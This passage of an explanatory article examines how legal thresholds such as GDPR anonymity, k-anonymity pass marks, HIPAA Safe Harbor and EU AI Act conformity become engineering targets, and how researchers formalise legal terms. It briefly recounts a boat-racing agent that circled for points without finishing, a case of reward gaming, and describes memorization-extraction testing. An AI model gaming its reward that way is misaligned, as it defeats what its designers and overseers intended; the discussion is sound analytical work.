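# Legal compliance thresholds as targets for AI safety properties

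## How a legal requirement becomes an engineering target

A legal threshold is the line between compliant and non-compliant conduct, as set by a law, a regulator's guidance or a recognized standard. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often take such a threshold as their technical safety goal. Laws use words that courts can apply to cases nobody foresaw, but engineers need something to measure. Developers therefore have to translate the threshold into a target property, which is a measurable feature of a dataset, a model or a process that they build and test for. For instance, a company that may publish only anonymous records might require every combination of age, sex and region in its table to describe at least twelve people.

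Some target properties serve the law's purpose well, but others are underspecified, meaning that a developer can fully meet them while a harm they should prevent still occurs. Three cases serve as running examples.

One engineering target is non-identifiable data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to data that no longer relates to an identifiable person, so developers remove, blur or aggregate details in records until nobody can reasonably identify a person from them.

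The next goal is to prevent verbatim copying. If a model outputs pages of a novel, the novelist's lawyers can use that output as clear evidence in court. Developers therefore test whether their models reproduce protected text word for word, and train or filter them to prevent this. Courts have also begun to rule on whether text stored inside a model is itself a copy.

The last is the documented evaluation, in which the target property is a process. A law, code or standard requires the developer to record or publish a test's method and result. Examples include bias audits of hiring software and the safety tests that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models run and write up, partly under new laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

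All of this concerns people and companies complying with the law. Researchers in a neighbouring field study how to make the AI system itself behave lawfully. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call this field legal alignment and distinguish it from the legal regulation of those who develop and deploy AI. In their examples, a legally aligned system would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product and would respect copyright when building a website, whether or not the law applies to software. A system's legal alignment and its developer's compliance can each exist without the other. A developer may follow every privacy rule when assembling its training data and still release an agent that defrauds customers; conversely, an agent that respects copyright may have been trained on books its developer had no right to copy.

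### Why developers build to the legal line

Liability is the most obvious reason to engineer to a legal threshold. Privacy laws "impose steep penalties upon rule breakers", as Cohen and Nissim wrote in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), and a company that has built its system to the regulator's standard can point to that if someone sues. Companies can also gain from meeting a threshold. Data that counts as anonymous is exempt from the GDPR, so its holder can reuse it, share it or train on it with far fewer constraints.

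Developers also want to know when they have finished. A list of tests gives them a natural stopping point, which the question "is this dataset safe?" lacks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, offers such a list in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data holders may safely treat data that passes the tests as anonymous. The board does not expect those who assessed their data under the previous guidance to start again, though it recommends that they recheck from time to time.

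A hospital buying software rarely has the staff to study a vendor's privacy engineering, so it is easier to ask for a certificate or a test report against a known standard. Regulators who must approve a document can do much the same. For example, drug companies have to supply the EU's medicines regulator with clinical reports fit for publication, along with a form on anonymisation. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), the company enters a target risk of re-identification and the risk that remains after anonymisation, which the agency expects to be at or below the target. The company also ticks a box to attest that it has done its due diligence.

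Ease of testing probably matters a good deal to engineers. A script can find the smallest group in a table in seconds and can be rerun after every change to the data, but it can't determine whether someone in the table will lose a job because of it.

### From purpose to pass mark

The GDPR's rule on anonymous data shows the whole chain, from a purpose through wording, guidance and metric to a number on a form.

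Under Article 1, the law sets rules for "the protection of natural persons with regard to the processing of personal data" and for the free movement of such data, two aims that can conflict.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the regulation does not cover anything outside that definition. Recital 26, one of the explanatory remarks that precede the articles, adds that one must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, "such as singling out", which means distinguishing a person from everyone else in a group, with or without learning their name. This wording narrows the test from harm to identifiability. The two overlap heavily but are not the same. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), which the EDPB is now replacing, lists among common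 errors failing to consider that properly anonymised data can still affect individuals, especially through profiling.

Regulators then have to explain in guidance what "reasonably likely" means. In 2014 the Working Party, an advisory body of EU privacy regulators, asked whether one can still single out a person, link records about them, or infer something about them. It also held that anonymisation must be irreversible. The EDPB keeps refined versions of these three criteria but requires only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant in reality, not zero. It also accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The key phrase in the legislation barely changed in those twelve years (the older directive had "likely reasonably"), but the case law of the EU's Court of Justice did, and the regulators' reading changed with it.

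That reading may change again. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Meanwhile, a 2026 draft from the Council of the EU would write the holder-by-holder test into law, but it differs from the regulators' view on one point. If a company cannot identify anyone in a dataset but passes it to a firm that can, the EDPB's view is that the data may become personal for the sender too, whereas under the Council's text it would be personal only for the recipient. A developer who treats today's guidance as if it were the statute is relying on the part of the chain that is easiest to change.

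The next step is to turn the criteria into a calculation. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical reports, which predates the GDPR and rests on the older EU rules, lets companies either show that a report satisfies all three criteria or assess the risk of re-identification. The agency concedes that hardly any report could satisfy all three and remain useful. Researchers need to link one patient's records across visits to judge whether a drug is safe, and drawing inferences is much of the point of publishing. So the agency recommends measuring the risk, and the measure it describes is 1 divided by the number of trial participants who share the same identifying attributes.

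That measure comes from k-anonymity, a property of a table in which every person shares their identifying attributes with at least k−1 others. The attributes in question, often called quasi-identifiers, are facts such as birth year or postcode that point to a person only in combination. The Working Party illustrated the idea, and its weakness, with five patients:

| Patient | Postcode starts with | Sex | Born in | Diagnosis |
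|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | Male | 1964 | Heart attack |
| B | 750 | Male | 1964 | Heart attack |
| C | 750 | Male | 1957 | Cholesterol |
| D | 750 | Male | 1957 | Heart attack |
| E | 750 | Male | 1957 | Cholesterol |

Patients C, D and E share one combination of birth year, sex and postcode, and A and B share the other. The smallest group has two members, so k is 2. Someone who knows that a neighbour born in 1957 is in the table has one chance in three of picking the right row; for a neighbour born in 1964 the chance is one in two. The highest risk in the table is therefore 0.5, and the average over all five rows is 0.4. *The Costs of Anonymization*, a case study with clinical data, explains that the maximum covers an attacker who already knows that the target is in the data, and the average covers one who does not. The medicines agency advises using the maximum for public release.

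Both men born in 1964 had a heart attack, so the neighbour has a 100 percent chance of learning the diagnosis without knowing which row is whose. The metric only measures the chance of finding the right row, which is 50 percent. Increasing k does not fix this by itself. With twelve men born in 1964, all with heart attacks, the measured risk would fall to 0.083, but the neighbour would still learn the diagnosis. A stricter property called l-diversity would rule out such groups, because it requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. The agency says that it may not recommend l-diversity for clinical reports, because l-diversity limits inferences too much.

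A metric still needs a pass mark, and the European Medicines Agency advises 0.09. A group of eleven gives 0.0909, which is slightly too high, so k must be at least 12. *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, also from the agency, records 12 as the smallest group for Zinbryta, a multiple sclerosis drug. The agency took the threshold from a report by the US Institute of Medicine and from earlier public releases of health data, not from Article 4 or Recital 26. It called the threshold conservative and left companies free to justify a different one. Yet once a company has adopted the threshold, the agency allows it to regard data that falls below it as "fully anonymised", which gives a statistical convention something very close to a legal status. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes a pharmaceutical company applying the same threshold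 to its scientific publications.

Even with a fixed pass mark, the result depends on how the company measures risk. On the agency's form, the company states which population it used to count group sizes, with options ranging from the patients in a single trial to all patients in a geographic area. A woman in her forties from a small country may be the only such patient in her trial but one of fifty across all similar trials. For the same document, her measured risk is then 1, a clear fail, if the company counts only her trial, and 0.02, a comfortable pass, if it counts all similar trials. Both counts are honest, but they rest on different assumptions about what an attacker knows. The choice of attributes also affects the result. The Working Party's list of common mistakes includes leaving quasi-identifiers out of the count, which raises k artificially.

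Guidance can also be wrong about a technique. The Working Party concluded that k-anonymity should make it impossible to single people out. Cohen and Nissim later proved that, under mild assumptions about the data and the anonymisation method, an attacker can use a k-anonymous release to do so.

### When a rule misses its purpose

In legal theory, a rule is over-inclusive if it prohibits conduct that its purpose gives no reason to prohibit, and under-inclusive if it permits conduct that its purpose gives good reason to prohibit. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used the speed limit to show that a sensible rule can be both. A limit of 55 miles per hour is meant to make driving safe, but it forbids an alert driver to do 60 on an empty, straight road and permits 50 in thick fog. Most places have such limits anyway, because a rule that only said "drive safely" would leave drivers unsure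 what was allowed and police arguing over what it meant. Showing that a rule is over- or under-inclusive is therefore not enough to judge it. The judgment also depends on how often the rule errs, how serious the errors are, and what problems the alternative would cause.

The requirement that k be at least 12 is also too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It blocks a table in which five people share a birth year and a favourite colour, though identifying them would hurt nobody, and it allows the table with the twelve men who had heart attacks.

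*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, names this failure and connects it to an older problem in AI safety research. Researchers in that field distinguish three specifications of a system. The ideal specification describes what the designers want, the design specification is what they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the one that best describes how the finished system behaves. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points. The agent collected the most points by driving in tight circles through the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and never finishing.

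For a legal rule, the ideal specification is its purpose, and the design specification is its text, including any stand-in terms the drafters chose. The revealed specification is what the rule does once courts and agencies apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when these effects fail to serve the purpose because a stand-in term does not adequately represent what it stands for.

The article's clearest example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US statute on copying music at home. Record companies and makers of taping equipment had fought for years over whether home taping was legal. Congress settled the matter with a safe harbor, a rule that treats anyone who takes the listed steps as compliant whatever the result. Consumers could copy freely, and buyers of digital recording equipment would pay a royalty in the purchase price. Congress also wanted a technical system to prevent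 digital copies of copies. It assumed that digital audio tape would become the standard household format and wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices", which it defined by their ability to copy "digital musical recordings". That second definition excluded anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, and so excluded recordings on hard drives.

Digital tape never caught on. When the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that the device copied no "digital musical recordings" and owed nothing under the act, because it only took files from a computer's hard drive. The judges recognized that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the act by passing music through a computer first, but they followed the text. Less than six years after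 Congress passed the act, it no longer covered the technology that mattered.

A legal threshold can become outdated even when its drafters chose it well. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised it to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine could control access to that level of performance. The same article presents this as a warning for rules that identify dangerous AI models by the computing power used in training.

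Companies may also deliberately treat a legal threshold as an engineering target. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the rules and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. A year later the department responded by changing the threshold to cover those chips as well.

The article deals with lawmakers who choose poor proxies. A developer who turns a rule into a metric adds a second specification, which can fail independently of the legislator's. Recital 26 might express the purpose of data protection well even if the developer's chosen value of k fails to serve it. A careful developer might also build to a property that protects people better than a clumsy statute requires.

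### Differential privacy, memorization and extraction

K-anonymity describes a finished table. Differential privacy describes the procedure that produces an output, and limits how far one person's data can change what comes out. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

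This means that whatever the procedure publishes, it was nearly as likely to publish the same thing without your data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two likelihoods can differ. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with your data as without it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it exceeds 22,000, which protects very little. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance, roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, and developers normally set it close to zero.

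Suppose δ is zero and an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain man is in the dataset. After seeing the output, the observer can rationally raise that estimate to at most 73 percent if ε is 1, or at most about 52 percent if ε is 0.1.

The five-patient table shows how the protection reduces accuracy. It contains three heart attacks, and would contain two without one of the men born in 1964. A standard way to publish the count under differential privacy is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The noise is typically about one patient at ε = 1 and about ten at ε = 0.1. Noise of ten patients makes the count worthless for a table of five but does no damage to one of fifty thousand. The privacy loss from repeated releases also adds up, so ten counts at ε = 0.1 together guarantee only ε = 1. For this reason, the Working Party warned against treating each query by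 itself.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. If a study finds that smokers fall ill more often, an insurer can apply the finding to a smoker who never took part. The EDPB similarly allows inferences about a person that don't rely on that person's data. To identify them, it proposes running the anonymisation with and without the person's record and checking whether the inference still works. This test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the parameter ε in differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one record, so someone has to decide what limit the law will accept.

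An AI model has no table of training data to inspect, so testers look for memorization by attempting extraction. Memorization is the storage of specific training data in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction is getting the model to output that data, verbatim or nearly so. A typical test gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and compares the continuation with the original. A long match on distinctive text is strong evidence that the model memorized the passage, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a different prompt might have extracted it.

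The property a developer needs to target depends on whether the law forbids only the output of protected text or also treats text stored in the model as a copy. A filter that blocks any output matching a protected text can reduce measured extraction to zero without changing the model's weights, which is enough only in the first case. Privacy law raises the same difficulty. The EDPB counts data extraction attacks among the ways a supposedly anonymous AI model can fail to be anonymous, so a developer who calls a model anonymous has to consider what a determined attacker could extract as well as what ordinary users see.

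## The case for building to the legal line

The unqualified view is that a developer who builds a system to meet the legal threshold, and tests that it does, has met the safety goal and can move on. Few authors defend the view in that form. Researchers who want developers to take their targets from law usually call law a minimum, and regulators who offer safe harbors tend to admit that some risk remains. The arguments for the view are still strong, and US hospitals have been acting on them for more than two decades.

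### Who decides what counts as harm

If a developer doesn't use the law as its target, someone in the company has to write one. That person might list rude language as a harm because users complain about it, and leave out price-fixing because they don't. Kolt and colleagues object that most current methods train AI systems to follow company-written policies or to please individual users, and that outsiders often can't see how a company chose its principles. The original constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, which no electorate approved.

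Legislatures are at least supposed to answer to the public. People can lobby their representatives, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons that a court can reject. Law also offers established ways to settle conflicts between values, such as proportionality tests, and each dispute that reaches a court makes the rules a little more complete. A company's list of principles may contain conflicting values and give little guidance on which should take priority.

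Kolt and colleagues write about how AI systems should behave, but their argument also applies to developers choosing a target property. An engineer who decides how much medical research to sacrifice for patients' privacy makes a trade-off that affects people who have never heard of the engineer's company. If a legislature has already made that trade-off, the engineer has a good reason to adopt its answer.

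In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI developers are an unrepresentative group, so the values they pick may lack democratic legitimacy, while law comes from a broad political process. Hernandez Delgado, in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), accepts only part of this, because laws can lag behind social change and carry the biases of dominant groups.

Kolt and colleagues make perhaps the best argument for taking targets from law, but they too reject the idea that lawful behaviour is enough. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, and say that law encodes only a small part of a community's values. Developers could aim further, for example at users' long-term health.

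### Why a precise rule can be cheaper

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which are precise requirements such as a speed limit, from open standards, which are general requirements such as "drive safely" (not the technical standards that engineers follow). In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between them as largely a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule, whereas a judge applying an open standard does it after the event, so everyone who wants to comply has to guess the answer beforehand.

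A precise rule usually costs more to write than an open standard but less to use. Suppose a rule on releasing patient records costs $2 million more to draft but saves each hospital $20,000 in expert advice per release. The rule pays for itself after 100 releases, but if hospitals make such a release only twice a decade, they are unlikely to recover the extra drafting cost. The cases also have to be reasonably alike, or the drafters must either write many rules or accept one that fits badly.

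Kaplow also argues that people who can cheaply find out what a law requires are more likely to act on it. An open standard may describe ideal conduct perfectly and still have little effect on a small clinic that can't afford to have it interpreted.

A precise legal line also gives vendors a shared threshold to test against, so buyers can compare their reports and inspectors can repeat the tests. If each vendor defines privacy for itself, one may score better only because its test is easier.

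### The HIPAA Safe Harbor

US health law offers both a rule and an open standard for de-identifying health records. The Privacy Rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health care providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and their contractors. Once these organisations have de-identified a record, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what they do with it. They can de-identify it in two ways, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

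Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree or certificate. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computing power and the supply of other data change, but the rule doesn't require one.

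Safe Harbor is the precise rule. The organisation removes 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

| Kind of information | What the organisation removes |
|---|---|
| Identity | Names; full-face photographs; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints |
| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
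| Devices and online traces | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
| Place | Any area smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if they cover more than 20,000 people |
| Time | All parts of a date except the year; exact ages over 89 |
| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

A record of a woman born on 14 March 1961, living in ZIP code 02139 and admitted on 3 June 2008 would keep her sex, the years 1961 and 2008, the digits 021 and her diagnosis. A script can make most of these changes, and an inspector can check them without knowing any statistics.

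The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. A hospital that notices "former president of the State University" in the occupation field can't leave it there. Having read studies about re-identification doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. HHS explains that assuming every recipient has a researcher's skills would defeat the rule's purpose of giving organisations "a simple method".

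HHS acknowledges that the remaining risk is very small but "not zero". NIST (2016), the US government's standards institute, called Safe Harbor a useful "bright line rule" for data scientists but warned that data that looks safe today might become identifiable after a future release.

The Safe Harbor list responds to a known attack. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data. She did it by matching his birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code to a voter list that cost $20. Safe Harbor removes two of those three details or makes them less precise.

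In 2010 the HHS office responsible for health information technology tested how well de-identification works. NIST's *De-Identification of Personal Information* (2015) describes the design. Researchers received 15,000 de-identified records of Hispanic patients admitted to one hospital system from 2004 to 2009. They also had a commercial file on 30,000 people and estimated from census data that it included about 5,000 of the patients. They then looked for people whose combination of sex, age and three-digit ZIP code appeared only once in each file.

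The hospital data contained 216 unique combinations and the commercial file contained 84. Twenty of these matched. When the researchers checked the matches, they found that 18 were wrong. The other two had the same last name, street address and phone number, but even those might have been relatives living together. Two in 15,000 is 0.013 percent; a more conservative calculation gave 0.22 percent.

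The result is encouraging, but old and narrow. About 10,000 of the patients weren't in the commercial file, so nobody could have used it to find them. Among the 5,000 who were, the rate is 0.04 percent. Neither rate is a national average, because the records came from one ethnic group in one hospital system. The researchers also matched on only three attributes. Garfinkel (2016) pointed out in *De-Identification and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* that such a test depends on the data available for matching, and that re-identification gets easier as more becomes available. The test also predates language models that can search for clues and match them automatically.

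*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks on all kinds of data, which re-identified about 26 percent of records on average. Twelve of the 14 targeted data that nobody had de-identified to a recognized standard. The HHS test was the only attack on health data that met such a standard. This pattern fits the case for the legal line, but the review called the evidence insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed that the lead author had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four researchers did paid consulting on de-identification, which gave them a commercial interest in the subject.

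*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* describes a later attack on records from an environmental health study of households in northern California. When the data included exact birth years, as Safe Harbor allows, the attackers correctly identified eight participants, about a quarter of the subset they examined. The study was small and covered only a few communities, so the figure doesn't apply to hospital data in general, but it shows that a dataset can meet the same legal line as the 2010 hospital records and carry a far higher risk. Sweeney explains in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination of facts that appears in both an anonymous file and a named one can connect them, even if the facts aren't demographic.

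### Keeping careful firms in business

Suppose two companies sell hospital data to researchers. One removes exact dates and the other keeps them. Researchers who study how long patients survive after surgery will pay more for the second company's data, so the more careful company loses customers. A developer that holds back a model for another month of testing also risks losing customers. If the law requires the same minimum of everyone, and somebody enforces it, no company can gain by going below it.

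American state governments' handling of hospital data suggests that publishing a good rule isn't enough to make organisations follow it voluntarily. Many states collect hospital discharge records but don't have to follow HIPAA when they release them. *Risks to Patient Privacy* cites a 2013 survey which found that 33 states sold or otherwise disclosed such data, and that only three of them de-identified it to a level consistent with HIPAA. Sweeney then tested Washington State's data and correctly matched 35 of 81 people named in news stories to their records. States don't compete for customers as companies do, so this isn't direct evidence of a race to the bottom.

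The same legal line can burden small organisations more than large ones. A large company can spread the cost of a statistician over hundreds of data releases, while a rural clinic may pay for one to approve a single table. A cheap, mechanical route like Safe Harbor narrows that gap, so a rule can be fairer to small organisations than a more accurate but open-ended standard.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

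The EU's AI Act applies the same thinking to AI systems, including those it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight are fairly general, and European standards bodies write detailed technical standards for them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonized standard. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show that it complies in some other way.

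The presumption is weaker than a safe harbor, because authorities can rebut it with evidence. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities must require the company to deal with the risk even if the system complies with the act. EU legislators evidently expected some compliant systems to be unsafe.

The mechanism also depends on standards that are late. The Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, largely because companies had no finished standards to work from. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Here the drafting cost in Kaplow's analysis takes the form of delay. Until a standard exists,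 a developer who wants to build to the line has only the act's general wording to follow.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act until a harmonized standard exists, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that such a standard would. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act, but its compliance is harder to compare with that of the others without a shared test.

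### Compliance as the definition of model safety

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the case for building to the legal line without qualification. It argues that existing lists of unsafe model behaviour are ad hoc, and proposes the AI Act and the GDPR as "gold standards" for language model safety. Under its definition, a verifier model examines a prompt or response, identifies the relevant legal provisions and applies them to decide whether the content is permitted or prohibited.

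To build a test, the researchers arranged the AI Act and the GDPR as trees, with chapters branching into articles and clauses. They gave every path through each tree to the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote one prohibited case and one permitted case per path. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. Three doctoral students rated 50 cases from each law for legal accuracy, coherence and relevance, and the average scores were all above 95 percent.

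Guessing would get half the answers right. The general-purpose models in the comparison, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 56 to 60 percent on the AI Act and 64 to 66 percent on the GDPR. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, scored about 48 percent on both. A small model that the team trained for the task scored 67 percent on the AI Act and 77 percent on the GDPR.

These scores show that a filter trained on ordinary safety categories doesn't necessarily recognize legal violations. They are weaker evidence about the law itself, because the correct answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and not from a court or regulator. When the same model later judged the cases, it scored only 59 percent on the AI Act and 64 percent on the GDPR. It may therefore have written cases with too few facts to settle the question, or labelled some of them wrongly. Either way, a developer who trained against this benchmark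 would be building to one model's reading of the law.

Hu and colleagues also asked their trained model to assign examples from four existing safety datasets to chapters of the two laws. It found no chapter for 16 to 20 percent of them. The team took this as a sign that most safety data can be converted into legal terms, which is reasonable, but anyone who uses these laws as the whole definition of safety has to explain what happens to the rest. Even when the model assigns an example to a chapter, that chapter may not define the harm involved. For the AI Act, most examples fell under the chapters on prohibited practices and on penalties, and the penalties chapter sets fines without defining any kind of harm.

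### When law is silent, late or written by the industry

The argument from legitimacy is strongest on questions that lawmakers have actually considered. If they chose to leave people free to do something, an engineer who blocks it is overruling them. But sometimes lawmakers didn't foresee the question, as when Congress wrote its home-taping rules around digital tape and missed music on hard drives. Nobody made a democratic choice about hard drives, so a developer can't claim a mandate for ignoring them. Kolt and colleagues add that free-speech protections may prevent a government from restricting some AI systems. In that case, the law's silence reflects limits on the state's power and isn't evidence that the output is harmless.

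Developers could try to fill gaps in the law by considering its purpose, but Hernandez Delgado argues that following the spirit of the law requires moral and social judgment, which brings back the disputes over values that a legal target was meant to avoid.

Updates can lag even for well-maintained rules. Safe Harbor requires organisations to use current census data when deciding which three-digit ZIP codes to hide. In April 2026 the HHS guidance still listed 17 such codes based on the 2000 census, with a warning not to rely on the list if newer data existed. A developer who copied the list into a script and missed the warning could break the rule. Other gaps are harder to fix with an update. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove includes fax numbers but not blood tests, although NIST cites a study in which four consecutive laboratory results were enough to single out 34 to 100 percent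 of patients in a research database, depending on the test.

Companies may help write the laws meant to control them. Kolt and colleagues raise this concern about AI systems that draft laws, and compare it to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The concern applies directly to technical standards, because industry experts sit on the committees that write them. It also exposes a weakness in the argument from legitimacy. A parliament may have voted for the general requirement, but developers usually build to more specific rules set by other bodies. For example, no legislature chose the European Medicines Agency's risk threshold of 0.09.

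Defenders of the legal line can answer that a company's own safety policy is a worse alternative, since it can also be silent or out of date and the company controls every word of it. Outsiders can challenge a statute in court or campaign to amend it, and they have some influence over technical standards too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonized standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required free access to several of them. This reply is persuasive if the choice is between an imperfect public rule and a private one. Yet a captured law can do damage that a poor company policy can't, because it gives public authority to the industry's preferred answer and may help a company defend itself after someone gets hurt.

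Developers can also do more than the law requires. The law's legitimacy gives them a reason to comply, but a legislature that sets a minimum hasn't objected to anyone exceeding it. The case for stopping at the legal line is therefore strongest where extra protection for one group would take something from another, as it can with health data. NCVHS (2017), the committee that advises HHS on health statistics and privacy, reported expert testimony that patients' privacy and the full use of their data might be on a "collision course". A hospital that deletes years as well as days from the dates in its records protects its patients' privacy slightly more, but researchers can no longer use those records to see whether a treatment's results changed over time.

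## The case for turning legal terms into provable properties

Developers can't build a system to meet a legal threshold until someone has worked out what the threshold requires. Recital 26 of the GDPR mentions "singling out" but doesn't define it, so experts who disagree about whether a table allows singling out have no agreed way to find out who is wrong. Some computer scientists and legal scholars therefore want a mathematical definition first. On the strictest version of their view, a legal term is a sound engineering target only once it has such a definition, because only then can a proof show that a claim of compliance is false.

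Proponents also have a practical reason for turning legal terms into provable properties. In slides for the 2023 AAAI workshop on privacy and AI (PPAI), the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim argued that courts and agencies could not keep up if even a small fraction of decisions needed human review. By contrast, a theorem about a technique covers every case that meets its assumptions.

### From statute to theorem

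A course lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, breaks the method into five steps. Researchers choose a concept from a legal standard, analyse it as lawyers would, build a mathematical model of it, check the model against the legal analysis, and compare the model with a technical definition such as differential privacy. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, calls the results "legal theorems". The fourth step matters most, because a correct proof about the wrong concept has no bearing on the law. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, therefore recommend combining legal and technical analysis.

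Legal language is vague, so any single model of it is open to dispute. Researchers therefore choose how strictly to model the law based on what they want to prove. To show that a technique complies, they model the law more strictly than any court is likely to read it, so a technique that passes should also pass under milder readings. To show that a technique fails, they model only a weak part of what the law requires, because a technique that fails this part also fails under any stricter reading.

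Most attention so far has gone to privacy law, but near access-freeness is a similar attempt for copyright. It limits how much more likely a model is to produce a given output than a model that was not trained on the protected work.

### A privacy game for student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) restricts what American schools may disclose from students' records. Schools may publish "directory information" such as names, but they generally need consent to disclose other personal information. Under the regulations, schools should guard against a "reasonable person in the school community" who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances.

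In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) turned this description into a game of the kind cryptographers use to test codes. Suppose a journalist wants the disciplinary record of a school's star basketball player. The journalist names the player before seeing any data, decides which directory information is public, and states how likely each private fact is for every student. The game draws private records at random from those likelihoods, runs the school's computation on them, and shows the journalist the result. The journalist wins by correctly guessing the private fact about the player.

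Anyone can win such a game by luck. If 80 percent of a school's students have a learning disability, an attacker who guesses that a given student has one will be right 80 percent of the time, even if the school publishes nothing. Nissim and colleagues therefore compare the game with a second one in which the attacker sees no result. A computation protects privacy if, for every attacker who sees its result, there is another with the same prior knowledge who doesn't see it and wins almost as often.

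"Almost" has a numerical meaning here. If the limit is a factor of 1.1, an attacker who could guess correctly 60 percent of the time can reach at most 66 percent. One who starts at 99 percent can reach at most 99.1 percent, because the chance of error can fall only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

Nissim and colleagues proved that every differentially private computation passes the game if its privacy parameter is set suitably. The game lets the attacker choose what a school publishes as directory information, which real attackers can't do, so it is probably harder to pass than FERPA. A school that uses differential privacy can therefore be fairly confident that it complies under many readings of the law. The proof doesn't show that other techniques fail.

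A computation that passes the game rules out some leaks that are easy to overlook. Suppose a school reports that one of its ten English-language learners reached the "proficient" level on a test. The student who got that score now knows that the other nine did worse. If the school had used such a computation, the student couldn't have learned this with certainty.

The game has gaps too. It assumes students' private facts are independent of each other, but a student whose identical twin has a learning disability is more likely to have one. FERPA also doesn't specify a number for the permitted factor, so somebody still has to choose it.

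### Predicate singling out

The GDPR doesn't describe an attacker, but in 2007 EU regulators gave examples of what singles a person out. A common surname won't pick out one person in a whole country but may well do so in a classroom. A description such as "the man wearing a black suit" can also be enough.

Cohen and Nissim built a model from this. In it, a dataset x = (x₁, …, xₙ) has one row for each of n people drawn at random from the same population. An anonymisation mechanism M turns the dataset into a release M(x), which might be a table, a map or a set of averages. The attacker sees the release and produces a predicate, a yes-or-no test on any person's record, such as "born on 15 March". The predicate isolates someone if exactly one row of the dataset passes.

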